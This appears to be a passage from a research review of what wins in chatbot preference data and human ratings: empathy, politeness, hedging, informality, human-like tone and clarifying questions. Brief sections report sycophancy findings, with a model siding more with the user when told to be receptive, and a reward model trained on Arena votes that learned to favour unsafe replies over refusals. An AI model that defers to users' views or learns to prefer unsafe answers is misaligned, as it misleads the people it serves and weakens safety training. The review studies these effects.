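These figures seem to conflict with the PRISM regressions, in which neither compassion nor respect clearly helped a reply win. One likely reason is that Findeis and colleagues compare only replies to the same message, whereas the regressions also reflect differences between conversations. But Findeis and colleagues test one trait at a time, so their estimate for empathy includes the effects of any traits that tend to accompany it.

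Length could explain why empathetic replies win more often, because these results don't control for it and wordier replies won 63.5% of the time in PRISM. But if raters cared only about which reply was wordier, empathetic replies could win that often only if they were always the wordier ones. In MultiPref, the wordier reply won 67.5% of the time, less often than the more empathetic one. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, although it could explain more of it if empathetic replies were usually much longer.

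The politeness results need more caution. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs on ten traits to check the AI's marks. When both saw a difference in politeness, they always agreed on which reply was politer, but their agreement on whether there was a difference barely exceeded chance (κ = 0.09). The marks also depend on which AI gives them. In a separate comparison of models, Gemini marked Gemini 2.5 Pro as much politer than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked it as less polite (−0.22). The two gave more similar figures for empathy (0.30 and 0.20), though the human check didn't include that trait.

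Warmth seems less welcome when it replaces advice. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising practical steps over advice about mindset raised a reply's win rate by 17 points. On Reddit, however, comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance gained 10 points. Reddit voters are mostly reading answers to someone else's question, so they can enjoy a story without needing advice.

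### Questions, hedging and balance

A question's effect also seems to depend on whether it comes with an answer. In Anthropic's data, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking for clarification gained 7 points. The raters may have been following their guidance, which discouraged such questions.

A question at the end of a reply is different because the reply may already have answered the user. Replies that ended with a follow-up question won 58% of the relevant pairs in PRISM and 59% in MultiPref, but only 43% in Arena. The PRISM figure agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that closing questions had a small benefit. Arena's voters may have less use for these questions if they came to compare two models and don't plan to continue the conversation.

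PRISM's participants favored balanced answers and penalized evasive ones, though both can be called "hedging". Movva and colleagues found that a neutral, formal tone gained 9 points, as did neutral discussion of religion, while asserting a definite opinion lost 8. Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14, but answering a question about abortion with substantive information gained 11. These results, based on features that nobody chose in advance, support the earlier finding that reasoning and nuance raise PRISM scores. They also fit the suspicion that polite refusals made respect look unpopular in controversial conversations.

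Elsewhere, raters mostly preferred definite answers. Replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points in Anthropic's data, and definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 on Reddit. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depended on the person's circumstances made almost no difference (+1).

Arena's voters had the strongest dislike of refusals, but estimates of how strong it was differ greatly. Movva and colleagues report an effect of −31 points, meaning the refusing reply won about 35% of the time. It won only 12.5% of the time in Findeis and colleagues' figures. The learned feature occurs in 16% of Movva and colleagues' pairs, while Gemini marked a difference in refusal in only 7% of its own sample. The learned feature probably includes milder cases, which would make the estimated effect smaller.

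### Talk that sounds human

Personal stories lowered scores in PRISM, perhaps because a chatbot has no past to tell stories about. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested a broader version of this idea by measuring how much a text sounds like a person talking. Their measure, HumT, compares how probable the older language model GPT-2 finds the text after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it finds the text after "it said":

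$$\text{HumT}(s)=\log\frac{P(\text{"he said" or "she said"}+s)}{P(\text{"it said"}+s)}$$

"Hello!" gets a positive score, and a line of code gets a negative one. Four students who labelled texts agreed substantially about which ones sounded human, and the scores matched their labels better than chance.

Preferred texts had lower HumT scores on average in all five datasets, which included PRISM, an earlier release of Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's data and the Reddit comments. The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where preferred replies were 4% less human-like. (The paper gives the average scores as 0.08 for preferred replies and 0.04 for the others, which would mean the opposite, so the two numbers are presumably swapped.) Greetings may be an exception, with preferred replies 3% more human-like, but that difference wasn't significant.

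The fifth dataset, UltraFeedback, contains an AI's preferences, which may differ from people's. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compares seven AI judges with Arena's voters. For all seven, the gap between the AI's judgments and the voters' varied with a reply's length and sentiment, before correction for the number of tests.

Cheng and colleagues compared simple averages without adjusting for which model wrote each reply, so their result doesn't show that raters disliked the human tone itself. Some of their examples compare weak models with stronger ones. In one, Dolly, an older model, answered "how old are you?" with "i am 30 years old" and lost to a model that said it was an AI. Replies with high HumT scores also tend to be shorter, and raters often prefer longer replies.

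HumT combines several qualities too. It correlates at 0.87 with a measure of social closeness and at 0.45 with one of warmth. Chosen replies could therefore score low because raters dislike false claims about being human, or chatty openings, even if they welcome empathy. That would reconcile the low scores with the success of empathetic replies in Findeis and colleagues' analysis of PRISM. The trait they studied that is closest to HumT, the use of "I", "we" and "you", made almost no difference in PRISM or Arena, but replies with more of these pronouns won 63.5% of the relevant pairs in MultiPref.

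To test the tone more directly, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which the chosen reply was the less human-like one. Three people then compared the trained model's reply with the original's for each of 500 messages. The majority preferred the trained model 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Some participants liked the original for being friendly. Others found its sympathy false, including one who wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". The training also made replies denser in information, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of tone.

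### Jokes, slang and offensive replies

Preferences about informality reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which reply had more of certain qualities, using the same definitions for 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone. PRISM's raters disliked that tone, and this was the largest effect of any quality in the comparison. Raters tended to prefer replies with flippant jokes on Reddit and in Arena, but not in Anthropic's data, where such jokes made a reply less likely to be chosen.

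Findeis and colleagues found the same reversal with a different AI judge. The more casual reply won 60% of the relevant pairs in Arena but 35% in PRISM. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one judge.

The datasets differ even more on offensiveness. The more offensive reply won 87% of the time in Arena, 28.5% in PRISM and 15% in MultiPref. These percentages come from few cases, since Gemini found a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 Arena pairs and about 2% of PRISM's. In the toxicity regressions, a higher toxicity score seemed to help a reply win. But PRISM's participants appear to dislike replies that Gemini judged more offensive, which makes it more likely that the positive coefficient came from sensitive words or chance.

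In Arena, toxic replies were often paired with refusals, but a dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain the votes. Voters also disliked replies that avoided sexual content, and this held when Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. Relatively few votes for unsafe replies can affect training. A reward model trained on Arena's votes chose the safe answer to only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The figure rose to 46.2% after the researchers reversed the winner in up to 1,000 pairs where voters had favoured an unsafe reply over a refusal.

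### Why the datasets disagree

Differences between raters may explain this, but the evidence is mixed. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same replies and broadly liked the same traits, though non-experts had a slightly stronger preference for wordy replies (0.37, against 0.30 to 0.32). In PRISM, Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in how people rated human-like tone by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. But neither comparison covers why people took part. Someone who visits Arena to see what a model will do may enjoy a rude joke more than a paid participant asked to discuss religion.

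The subject of the conversation probably matters more. PRISM's participants often wrote about abortion, war or their values, and a flippant reply on these subjects can seem careless. The same tone might suit an Arena user who asked for a funny poem. A direct test would compare the effect of informality in replies to similar messages from both datasets, and much of the data is already public.

Community Alignment gave its participants the same instruction as PRISM for starting conversations about values, but its replies came from one model that had to produce four answers with diverse values. Its replies therefore differed from one another mostly in content, while PRISM's often differed in whether they answered at all.

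Raters can also strongly dislike a topic or quality because replies bring it up at the wrong moment. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although 75% of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. Compassion could look unpopular for the same reason in a dataset where chatbots offer it to people who only want a recipe.

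Finally, findings can appear to conflict because they were measured differently. The favoured Reddit comments were less human-like according to HumT, yet Movva and colleagues found that slang and anecdotes helped. Only Movva and colleagues controlled for length. If popular comments tend to be long, and long comments tend to have low HumT scores, both results could be correct.

These conflicts are a problem for developers, who often mix several datasets in training. PRISM and Arena raters have opposite preferences about informality, so a reward model trained on both might learn an average that suits neither group.

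Each number in the table is the win rate of the reply with more of the quality minus the win rate of its rival, in percentage points. A sign without a number shows only the direction of the gap. The table reverses the sign for any learned feature that describes the opposite quality. Only Movva and colleagues' figures control for length, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Quality of the reply | Source | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | Anthropic's data | Community Alignment | Reddit |
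|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth: more empathetic | Findeis and colleagues | +27 | +7 | +45 | | | |
| Warmth: anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | Movva and colleagues | | | | | | +10 |
| Questions: ends with a follow-up question | Findeis and colleagues | +16 | −14 | +18 | | | |
| Questions: asks for clarification instead of advising | Movva and colleagues | | | | −7 | | |
| Hedging: admits limits or uncertainty | Findeis and colleagues | −4 | −18 | +6 | | | |
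| Hedging: uncertain or qualified instead of definite | Movva and colleagues | | | | −14 | +1 | −8 |
| Balance: neutral instead of opinionated | Movva and colleagues | +8 | | | | | |
| First-person talk: more "I", "we" and "you" | Findeis and colleagues | +1 | −3 | +27 | | | |
| First-person talk: more human-like tone | Cheng and colleagues | − | − | | − | | − |
| Informality: more casual language | Findeis and colleagues | −30 | +20 | +20 | | | |
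| Informality: slang, jokes or exclamations | Movva and colleagues | − | + | | − | | +7 |

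## Studies in which people score compassion and respect directly

In most of the work on preference data, software judged how warm or polite a reply was. Psychologists and medical researchers usually ask people to read a reply and rate how compassionate or empathetic it seems, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Chatbots do very well in these studies. That seems at odds with the PRISM regressions, in which more compassion raised a typical score by only about a point and didn't clearly make a reply more likely to win.

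### Compassion scores for chatbots and people

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in Canada and the United States. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. For each account, participants read one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply reflected the writer's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. The researchers reversed the impersonal rating and averaged the three. Participants then chose the reply that dealt better with the experience.

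The researchers compared GPT-4 with strong human writers. For the first two experiments, ten online participants replied to all the accounts, and the researchers kept only the five most compassionate writers. For the last two, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies.

In the first experiment, participants weren't told who wrote the replies, and GPT-4 averaged 4.08 for compassion against 3.50 for the selected writers (d = 0.73; by convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one). GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers was 0.83 points when participants weren't told who wrote the replies, and they chose its reply 74% of the time. The volunteers' training didn't seem to help them here, since raters found the selected online writers just as compassionate. In all four experiments, GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.85 points against 0.32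 in the first).

The participants were judging replies to someone else, and a person in distress might judge differently. They also answered three questions about compassion just before choosing a reply, which may have given compassion more weight in their choice. The main analyses don't adjust for the length of the replies.

The best-known early study in health care is by Ayers and colleagues (2023). As *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) recounts, clinicians rated physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions from Reddit without knowing who had written each answer. They gave 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. But the physicians were answering strangers in their spare time, and ChatGPT's answers were longer.

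Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 such studies. Chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in 13, and human dermatologists came out ahead in the other two. The researchers pooled 13 studies and found an average lead for ChatGPT of 0.87 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a random ChatGPT score beats a random human one is

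$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.87}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.73$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Howcroft and colleagues put the lead at roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

The results behind that average ranged from a human lead of 0.99 standard deviations to a chatbot lead of 2.08, a far wider spread than chance would produce. Nearly all the studies made up their own scales, and most asked a single question. Some questions asked about two things at once, such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" Only Maida and colleagues (2024) used a validated questionnaire, which has ten items and is scored from 10 to 50. Their participants rated ChatGPT above neurologists by 1.38 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest chatbot lead in the pooled results. The questionnaire may explain the small lead, since people can easily answer a single question about empathy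 from a general impression of the reply, but one study isn't enough to show that.

The length of a reply also affects its empathy score. In Soroudi and colleagues' (2024) study of questions about breast reconstruction, which Howcroft and colleagues include, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher for empathy than the clinicians' answers, but its brief answers did not score significantly differently from the clinicians'. The study was small, so it may have missed a real advantage for the brief answers.

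### How much of the score belongs to the author

Nearly all the raters in the health-care studies judged replies without knowing which came from a machine. Chatbot users know they are reading a machine's reply, and knowing this lowers the score. Researchers can measure by how much only by varying the text and the stated author separately.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, did this with 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions. Each of 1,454 American participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers told them that a physician or a chatbot had written it, which was true for some participants and false for others. These are the average empathy scores:

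| | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Reading down the columns, ChatGPT's text was worth 1.07 points under one label and 0.97 under the other, or 1.02 on average. Reading across the rows, the physician's label was worth 0.35 and 0.25 points, or 0.30 on average. So the text mattered about three times as much as the supposed author. If T is the advantage of the chatbot's text and L the advantage of a human label, then with honest labels

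$$\text{chatbot's lead} = T - L = 1.02 - 0.30 = 0.72$$

which is also the difference between the two honest cells of the table (3.30 − 2.58).

Ovsyannikova and colleagues' second and third experiments allow the same calculation, because some participants saw accurate labels and others saw none. The calculation uses the lead without labels in place of T.

| Experiment | Lead from the text (T) | Lead with honest labels (T − L) | Share of T that the labels cancel |
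|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues: ChatGPT and physicians | 1.02 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues: GPT-4 and selected writers | 0.65 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues: GPT-4 and crisis volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 54% |

Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that in an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), participants who received replies themselves felt equally heard by people and by AI when the labels were accurate, although the AI's replies were better received overall. Estimates of how much labels reduce the AI text's advantage therefore range from under a third to all of it. Labels may matter more when people see a human reply and an AI reply side by side, as in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, or when the reply is about their own lives.

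Ruben and colleagues' figure for the label is also less certain than their figure for the text. They recruited 2,484 people and excluded over a thousand, including anyone who couldn't correctly say who the supposed author was. In the final sample, 978 people saw the physician label and only 476 saw the chatbot label. If the exclusions caused this imbalance, the two groups may have differed in more than the label. The reported degrees of freedom also imply that the paper's effect sizes (partial η² of 0.60 for the text and 0.17 for the label) describe average scores for each question. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between raters, so the 0.60 doesn't mean that the text explains 60% of the variation in individual scores.

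Other researchers have varied only the label saying who wrote the message. In nine studies with over 6,000 participants, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found that people rated AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also found it less empathic. The first experiment in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) found the same pattern when it compared three labels with about 350 people each. Advice labelled as human scored higher for empathy than advice labelled as AI (d = 0.27), and advice labelled as "human + AI" scored no higher than advice labelled as AI.

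When raters compare two chatbots, as in PRISM, they know that machines wrote both replies. If knowing this lowered every score by 0.3 points, the comparison would not change. But Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared emotion and care were mainly responsible for the label effects. Knowing that a machine wrote the reply may barely change how a student rates "It makes sense that studying feels impossible" but greatly lower the rating of "my heart aches for you". Raters who know they are talking to a machine could then reward expressions of shared emotion less than blind raters do.

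### Respect, politeness and deference

A reply can show respect for someone's view and still reject it. Suppose the student skipped the exam without writing to anyone and asks whether that was wrong. "Yes, you should have told them" and "I can see why you couldn't face writing that week, but you should have told them" give the same answer, but the second shows what psychologists call conversational receptiveness. This includes acknowledging the other person's view, pointing out common ground, hedging and putting things positively.

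Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether people value receptiveness when the verdict stays the same. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the replies in the experiment said the poster was in the wrong. Language models rewrote each reply to be more receptive, keeping the verdict and changing the length by no more than a few words on average. 200 participants each read five posts with both versions of a reply and rated the quality of each version from 1 to 7.

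The rewrite raised the quality of Reddit users' replies by 1.50 points, but raised the quality of language models' replies by only 0.13 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). The rewriting had changed the two groups by similar amounts on an automated measure of receptiveness, 2.70 standard deviations for the human replies and 2.20 for the models'. Quality therefore rose by about 0.56 points per standard deviation in the human replies and 0.06 in the models'.

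Much of that difference probably arises because the models' original replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones. Participants also judged which version the poster would be more likely to listen to, on a scale from −2 to +2. Their preference for the rewrite was 1.00 for human replies and 0.24 for the models' replies. This preference fell by 0.35 for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original, so a gap of 1.4 standard deviations would account for about 0.5, or roughly two-thirds of the difference. The Reddit comments were also sometimes harsh or little more than a verdict, so their rewrites may have gained partly from losing an insult or from better prose.

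The rewrites of human replies gained slightly more (1.66 points) among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the result.

Isley and colleagues' main concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to its user. Existing tests count validation and positive wording as signs of it. When the researchers made human comments more receptive, the comments scored as more sycophantic, although the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of them. Training a chatbot to do well on such a test could therefore remove a manner that people like.

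But respect and deference aren't completely independent in practice. The researchers compared a model's verdict when the poster told the story with its verdict on a neutral, third-person version. On their scale, 0.5 means the change of perspective makes no difference, and higher values mean the model sides with the user. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model decided on its answer first and then rewrote it to be more receptive, its score was 0.48.

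A rater's score for respect or politeness can also cover very different kinds of wording. Linguists distinguish positive politeness, such as compliments and expressions of interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing on the listener by hedging or being indirect. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao, 2026) found that human evaluators preferred replies written by language models over those written by people in open-ended social scenarios. Yet the models relied on negative politeness even where people would have built rapport. If a student shows off a good essay and the chatbot answers that it "might perhaps work quite well", the student may take the hedging for criticism. The evaluators judged whole replies, so their preference doesn't show that they liked the hedging.

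People and language models also seem to mean different things by "constructive", the quality that Jigsaw appears to have released under the name "reasoning". In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) showed 103 people in India and the United States pairs of comments on homophobic or Islamophobic threads. GPT-4 had written both comments from the same stance. One argued by formal logic, and the other weighed opposing views and looked for a middle ground. People and GPT-4 both called the balanced comment constructive more often than the logical one, but GPT-4 did so "2.46 times" as often as people.

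That figure must be a ratio of odds, because 2.46 times any share above half would exceed 100%. If people chose the balanced comment in 60% of pairs, GPT-4 would have chosen it in about 79%. When explaining their choices, people put more weight on logic and facts than GPT-4 did, while GPT-4 stressed politeness and the inclusion of several viewpoints. A researcher who replaces Jigsaw's reasoning classifier with a language-model judge could therefore partly measure politeness.

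Participants also compared GPT-4's comments with comments that other people had written unaided. They were 8.51 times as likely to choose GPT-4's comment as the more constructive one, or about 89% of pairs. For comments that people had written with GPT-4's help, the figure was 3.19 times, or 76%. As with compassion, the model's comments were longer than people's, so their manner may not fully explain the result.

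### Empathy and curiosity scores for whole conversations

Few datasets contain human scores for both compassion and curiosity in chatbots. One comes from a 2025 competition in which teams built programs to predict people's scores for conversations with chatbots. The scores covered ten qualities, including empathy, curiosity, trust and overall quality. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) describe the data and their own entries in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Conversations*.

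The human scores have serious problems. The organisers supplied 185 conversations for training and 120 for the final test, and only one annotator scored each training conversation. In the training data, empathy scores ranged from 1 to 12 and curiosity scores from 0 to 100, although most curiosity scores fell between 6 and 10. Some annotators probably used a ten-point scale and others a hundred-point one. In the test data, both sets of scores ranged from 1 to 10.

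Elizabeth and colleagues tried language models with written instructions and trained two kinds of smaller model on the scores. The table shows how well each program's scores correlated with people's on the test conversations. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement on the order, and 0 means no agreement. The baseline is the organisers' own language-model judge.

| Quality | Instructed language models | Regression models | Classification models | Baseline |
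|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| Curiosity | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Overall quality | 0.31 | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0.38 |

No program predicted empathy well enough to be useful. The competition ranked entries by the size of the correlation and ignored its sign, so a program that tended to rank empathetic conversations lower (−0.17) placed as well as one that tended to rank them higher (0.17). Curiosity was easier to predict, perhaps because questions are easy to spot in the text.

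The regression models had reached 0.68 for curiosity on an earlier set of conversations. They did similarly well on relevance, proactivity and avoiding repetition, which had the same mismatched scales. I suspect they had learned to identify which batch a conversation came from, which would predict the scores well without detecting curiosity.

Noise in the human scores also limits how well any program can do. If a single person's score has reliability ρ, even a program that measures the quality perfectly will have a correlation with that score of only

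$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

For compassion in news comments, agreement was 0.442 among trained annotators and 0.217 among the crowd, which would limit correlations to about 0.66 and 0.47. Empathy in conversations may be easier or harder to judge, but the correlation of 0.17 is far below both limits. The programs had fewer than 13 billion parameters, so a current large model could do better, but somebody would first need to collect cleaner scores to show it.

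### Detecting the halo effect

The halo effect can make separate qualities look related. Suppose compassion and clarity are unrelated in a set of replies, but general liking accounts for 40% of the variance in raters' scores for each. The two scores will then correlate at 0.4. A researcher might conclude that compassionate replies are clearer, or that clarity makes a reply seem compassionate.

Ruben and colleagues' participants scored five things, and all five followed the same pattern. The table shows how many points, on average, ChatGPT's text added to each score and how many the physician's label added.

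| What participants rated | ChatGPT's text | Physician's label |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Quality of information | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| How much they'd like a doctor to answer this way | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Trust | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| How good the answer was | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A strong halo effect would produce these scores, but they don't prove there was one. ChatGPT's answers contained more biomedical information as well as more sympathy, so they may have deserved higher marks on every row. The label column is slightly stronger evidence, because people rated the information in identical answers higher when the label said a physician had written them. But they could reasonably expect a physician's information to be more reliable.

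A better test changes something that should affect one quality and not another. In the medical-advice experiment with three labels, the human label raised empathy and reliability by about the same amount (d = 0.27 and 0.28) but had no effect on how easy the advice was to understand, so participants weren't simply rating everything higher. A halo effect could still link empathy and reliability. A researcher could test for one by adding a factual error to a compassionate reply. If the compassion score falls even though the kind words are unchanged, part of that score reflected general approval of the reply.

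Researchers can have one group score only compassion and another only overall quality, so that one person's liking for a reply can't raise both scores. If the correlation is much weaker than when the same people score both, the difference is probably halo, provided each reply has enough raters in both designs. Ruben and colleagues did something similar when they had eleven research assistants, who didn't know that AI was involved, code the answers for particular features. On a three-point scale, the assistants found more validation and concern in ChatGPT's answers (1.81 against 1.19) and rated the physicians' answers as far more rushed (2.42 against 1.11). They saw no difference in medical jargon, which suggests that they could tell some qualities apart and that ChatGPT's lead in empathy can't be all halo.

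Factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, is less decisive. If one group includes nearly all the questions, raters may be scoring a single overall impression. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, used factor analysis on people's descriptions of chatbots in three experiments with 395 participants. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from human personality tests, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate trait. People evidently distinguish some qualities in a chatbot, though perhaps not all those on a questionnaire. But qualities can also rise and fall together because chatbots really combine them, and factor analysis can't distinguish this from a halo.

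In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' last experiment, participants also scored how understanding, validating and caring each reply was, and these scores partly accounted for GPT-4's lead in compassion. The halo effect weakens this explanation, because the same people gave both sets of scores. Someone who simply preferred GPT-4's reply could have scored it higher on everything, and the analysis would have produced much the same result.

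To get more training examples, Elizabeth and colleagues added conversations from two older datasets that had no empathy scores, and used the scores for "likeable" instead. This creates a halo effect, because a program trained on these data learns partly to rate a chatbot as empathetic when people like it.

### Why high compassion scores can carry little weight

A direct score measures how much compassion raters see in a reply, while the PRISM regressions estimate how much raters value more of it. Raters can score a reply as very compassionate without wanting more compassion.

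The two kinds of study also compare different replies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues, like the health-care researchers, compared chatbots with people, who are often brief or blunt in writing. PRISM's raters compared chatbots with one another. If compassion works as receptiveness did in Isley and colleagues' experiment, adding some to a reply that has none helps much more than adding more to a reply that already has some, as most chatbot replies do. When replies differ little in compassion, the classifier's errors account for a larger share of the differences in its scores, which shrinks the coefficient further.

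The subject also matters. Half of the accounts in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study described bad experiences, and every reply was supposed to be empathetic. PRISM's participants more often wanted a recipe or an argument about abortion, where sympathy is less relevant. Unlike the blind raters, they also knew that machines had written the replies.

Finally, a direct score for compassion probably reflects other qualities too. ChatGPT's answers to patients were kinder, but they were also more structured, informative and unhurried. A blind rater can give a higher empathy score for all of these qualities, while Kyrychenko and colleagues' regression would credit some of the effect to reasoning and nuance.

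Even if AI has a real lead in compassion, people may still choose a human. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people tend to prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate AI's higher, and that some prefer it even when they have to wait. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* makes the same point, and notes that most earlier experiments assigned people to a source instead of letting them choose one.

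How much compassion affects overall scores when people compare chatbots is still an open question, but a fairly simple experiment could answer it. Researchers could write several versions of each chatbot reply with the same advice and length but different amounts of compassion, and tell all the raters that a machine wrote them. One group would give only overall scores, and another would score only compassion, to confirm that the versions really differ. The messages being answered should include both requests for recipes and accounts of grief, because averaging over both could hide a large effect in one.

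## Experiments on chatbots that ask questions or tell personal stories

In PRISM, replies with personal stories got lower scores and won less often, while curious replies got lower scores but won slightly more often. The ratings don't show why, because participants scored a question before the chatbot could use their answer, and nobody asked them why they scored a story low. Other researchers have followed conversations past the question, or asked people what a machine can truthfully say about itself.

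### How the preferred reply depends on when people rate it

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot, "When is Mother's Day?" Sixty live in the United States, where it falls in May, and 40 live in Britain, where it usually falls in March. The chatbot could reply "The second Sunday in May," or it could ask "Are you in the US or the UK?" and then give everyone the right date. Suppose also that people rate a correct answer 90, a wrong answer 20, a question the chatbot hasn't yet followed with an answer 50, and a correct answer that took an extra turn 80.

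| When people rate | Direct answer, average score | Question, average score | Share who prefer the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reply, by paid raters who assume the date is right | 90 | 50 | 100% |
| After the first reply, by the users themselves | 62 | 50 | 60% |
| At the end, if British users never get the right date | 62 | 80 | 60% |
| At the end, if British users correct the chatbot and then score it 70 | 82 | 80 | 60% |

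The direct answer has the higher average after one reply. By the end, the question is ahead if the British users never get the right date, but not if they can easily correct the chatbot. In general, asking gives the higher average when

$$c < (1-p)\,m$$

where c is the number of points an extra turn costs, p is the share of people the direct answer suits, and m is the number of points it loses with everyone else. Here c is 10 and p is 0.6. The right-hand side is 28 when the wrong date stands (m = 70) and 8 when users correct it (m = 20).

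The last column changes less. Even at the end, the 60 Americans prefer the direct answer, because it gave them the right date sooner. A reward model trained on the choices would score the direct answer higher by ln(60/40), about 0.4, whether the users chose early or late. Asking for ratings later can teach a chatbot to ask this question only if training uses the scores or counts how many people got what they needed.

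A chatbot could also give both dates at once. That works when there are only two countries to cover, but not for a request like "Improve my essay", which could mean many things.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters who see a single turn favour complete answers that presume one meaning. They propose that each rater answer the chatbot's question, read its next reply and check whether it gives the answer they expected. The initial reply that leads to the expected answer for the most raters wins, and a direct answer wins ties. The Mother's Day question would win by 100% to 60%. A question that led to the expected answer for only 61% would also win, because the extra turn counts against a question only in a tie.

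The researchers tested the scheme with simulated users. The data came from real Google searches for which annotators had found one or more acceptable answers. For each answer, a program simulated a user who expected that answer and replied to the chatbot's question accordingly. The researchers trained three small language models to ask questions, then trained them further to prefer the better of several candidate questions. One version ranked the candidates by the answers they led to, and another ranked them with an existing reward model trained on single-turn preferences.

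The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model gives most of the expected answers and few wrong ones.

| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, after training with the single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
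| Asks, after training on the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model helped Llama 2, barely helped Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3, so it seems to be bad at picking useful questions. But this test compared questions only with other questions, and no person rated any of them, so it doesn't show that human raters penalise questions.

The simulation may also overstate the benefit of asking clarifying questions. Asking them raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one correct answer. The researchers take this to mean that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. But the program playing the user knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded its replies only when they contained that answer outright, so it could still have given hints that a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give.

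Deciding when to ask a question was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer matched people's labels of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Random choices with the same share of direct answers would have matched 52.1% of the time.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. They reward a reply m by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

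$$\text{reward}(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far}+m+\text{later turns})\big]$$

A language model plays the user in the later turns. The reward R goes up when the conversation achieves the user's goal and when a language-model judge rates it as engaging, and goes down as the user has more text to read and write. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code right away, with extra steps the user didn't request, and the other first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness rated the code higher, but the question received a higher reward when later turns were included.

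### What people do after answering a question

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with a chatbot and rate the conversation every three turns. Some used an ordinary Llama model, some used the same model instructed to ask questions, and some used CollabLLM. Ratings of the ordinary model fell between turns 6 and 9, while those of the other two rose over time, and CollabLLM's were the highest.

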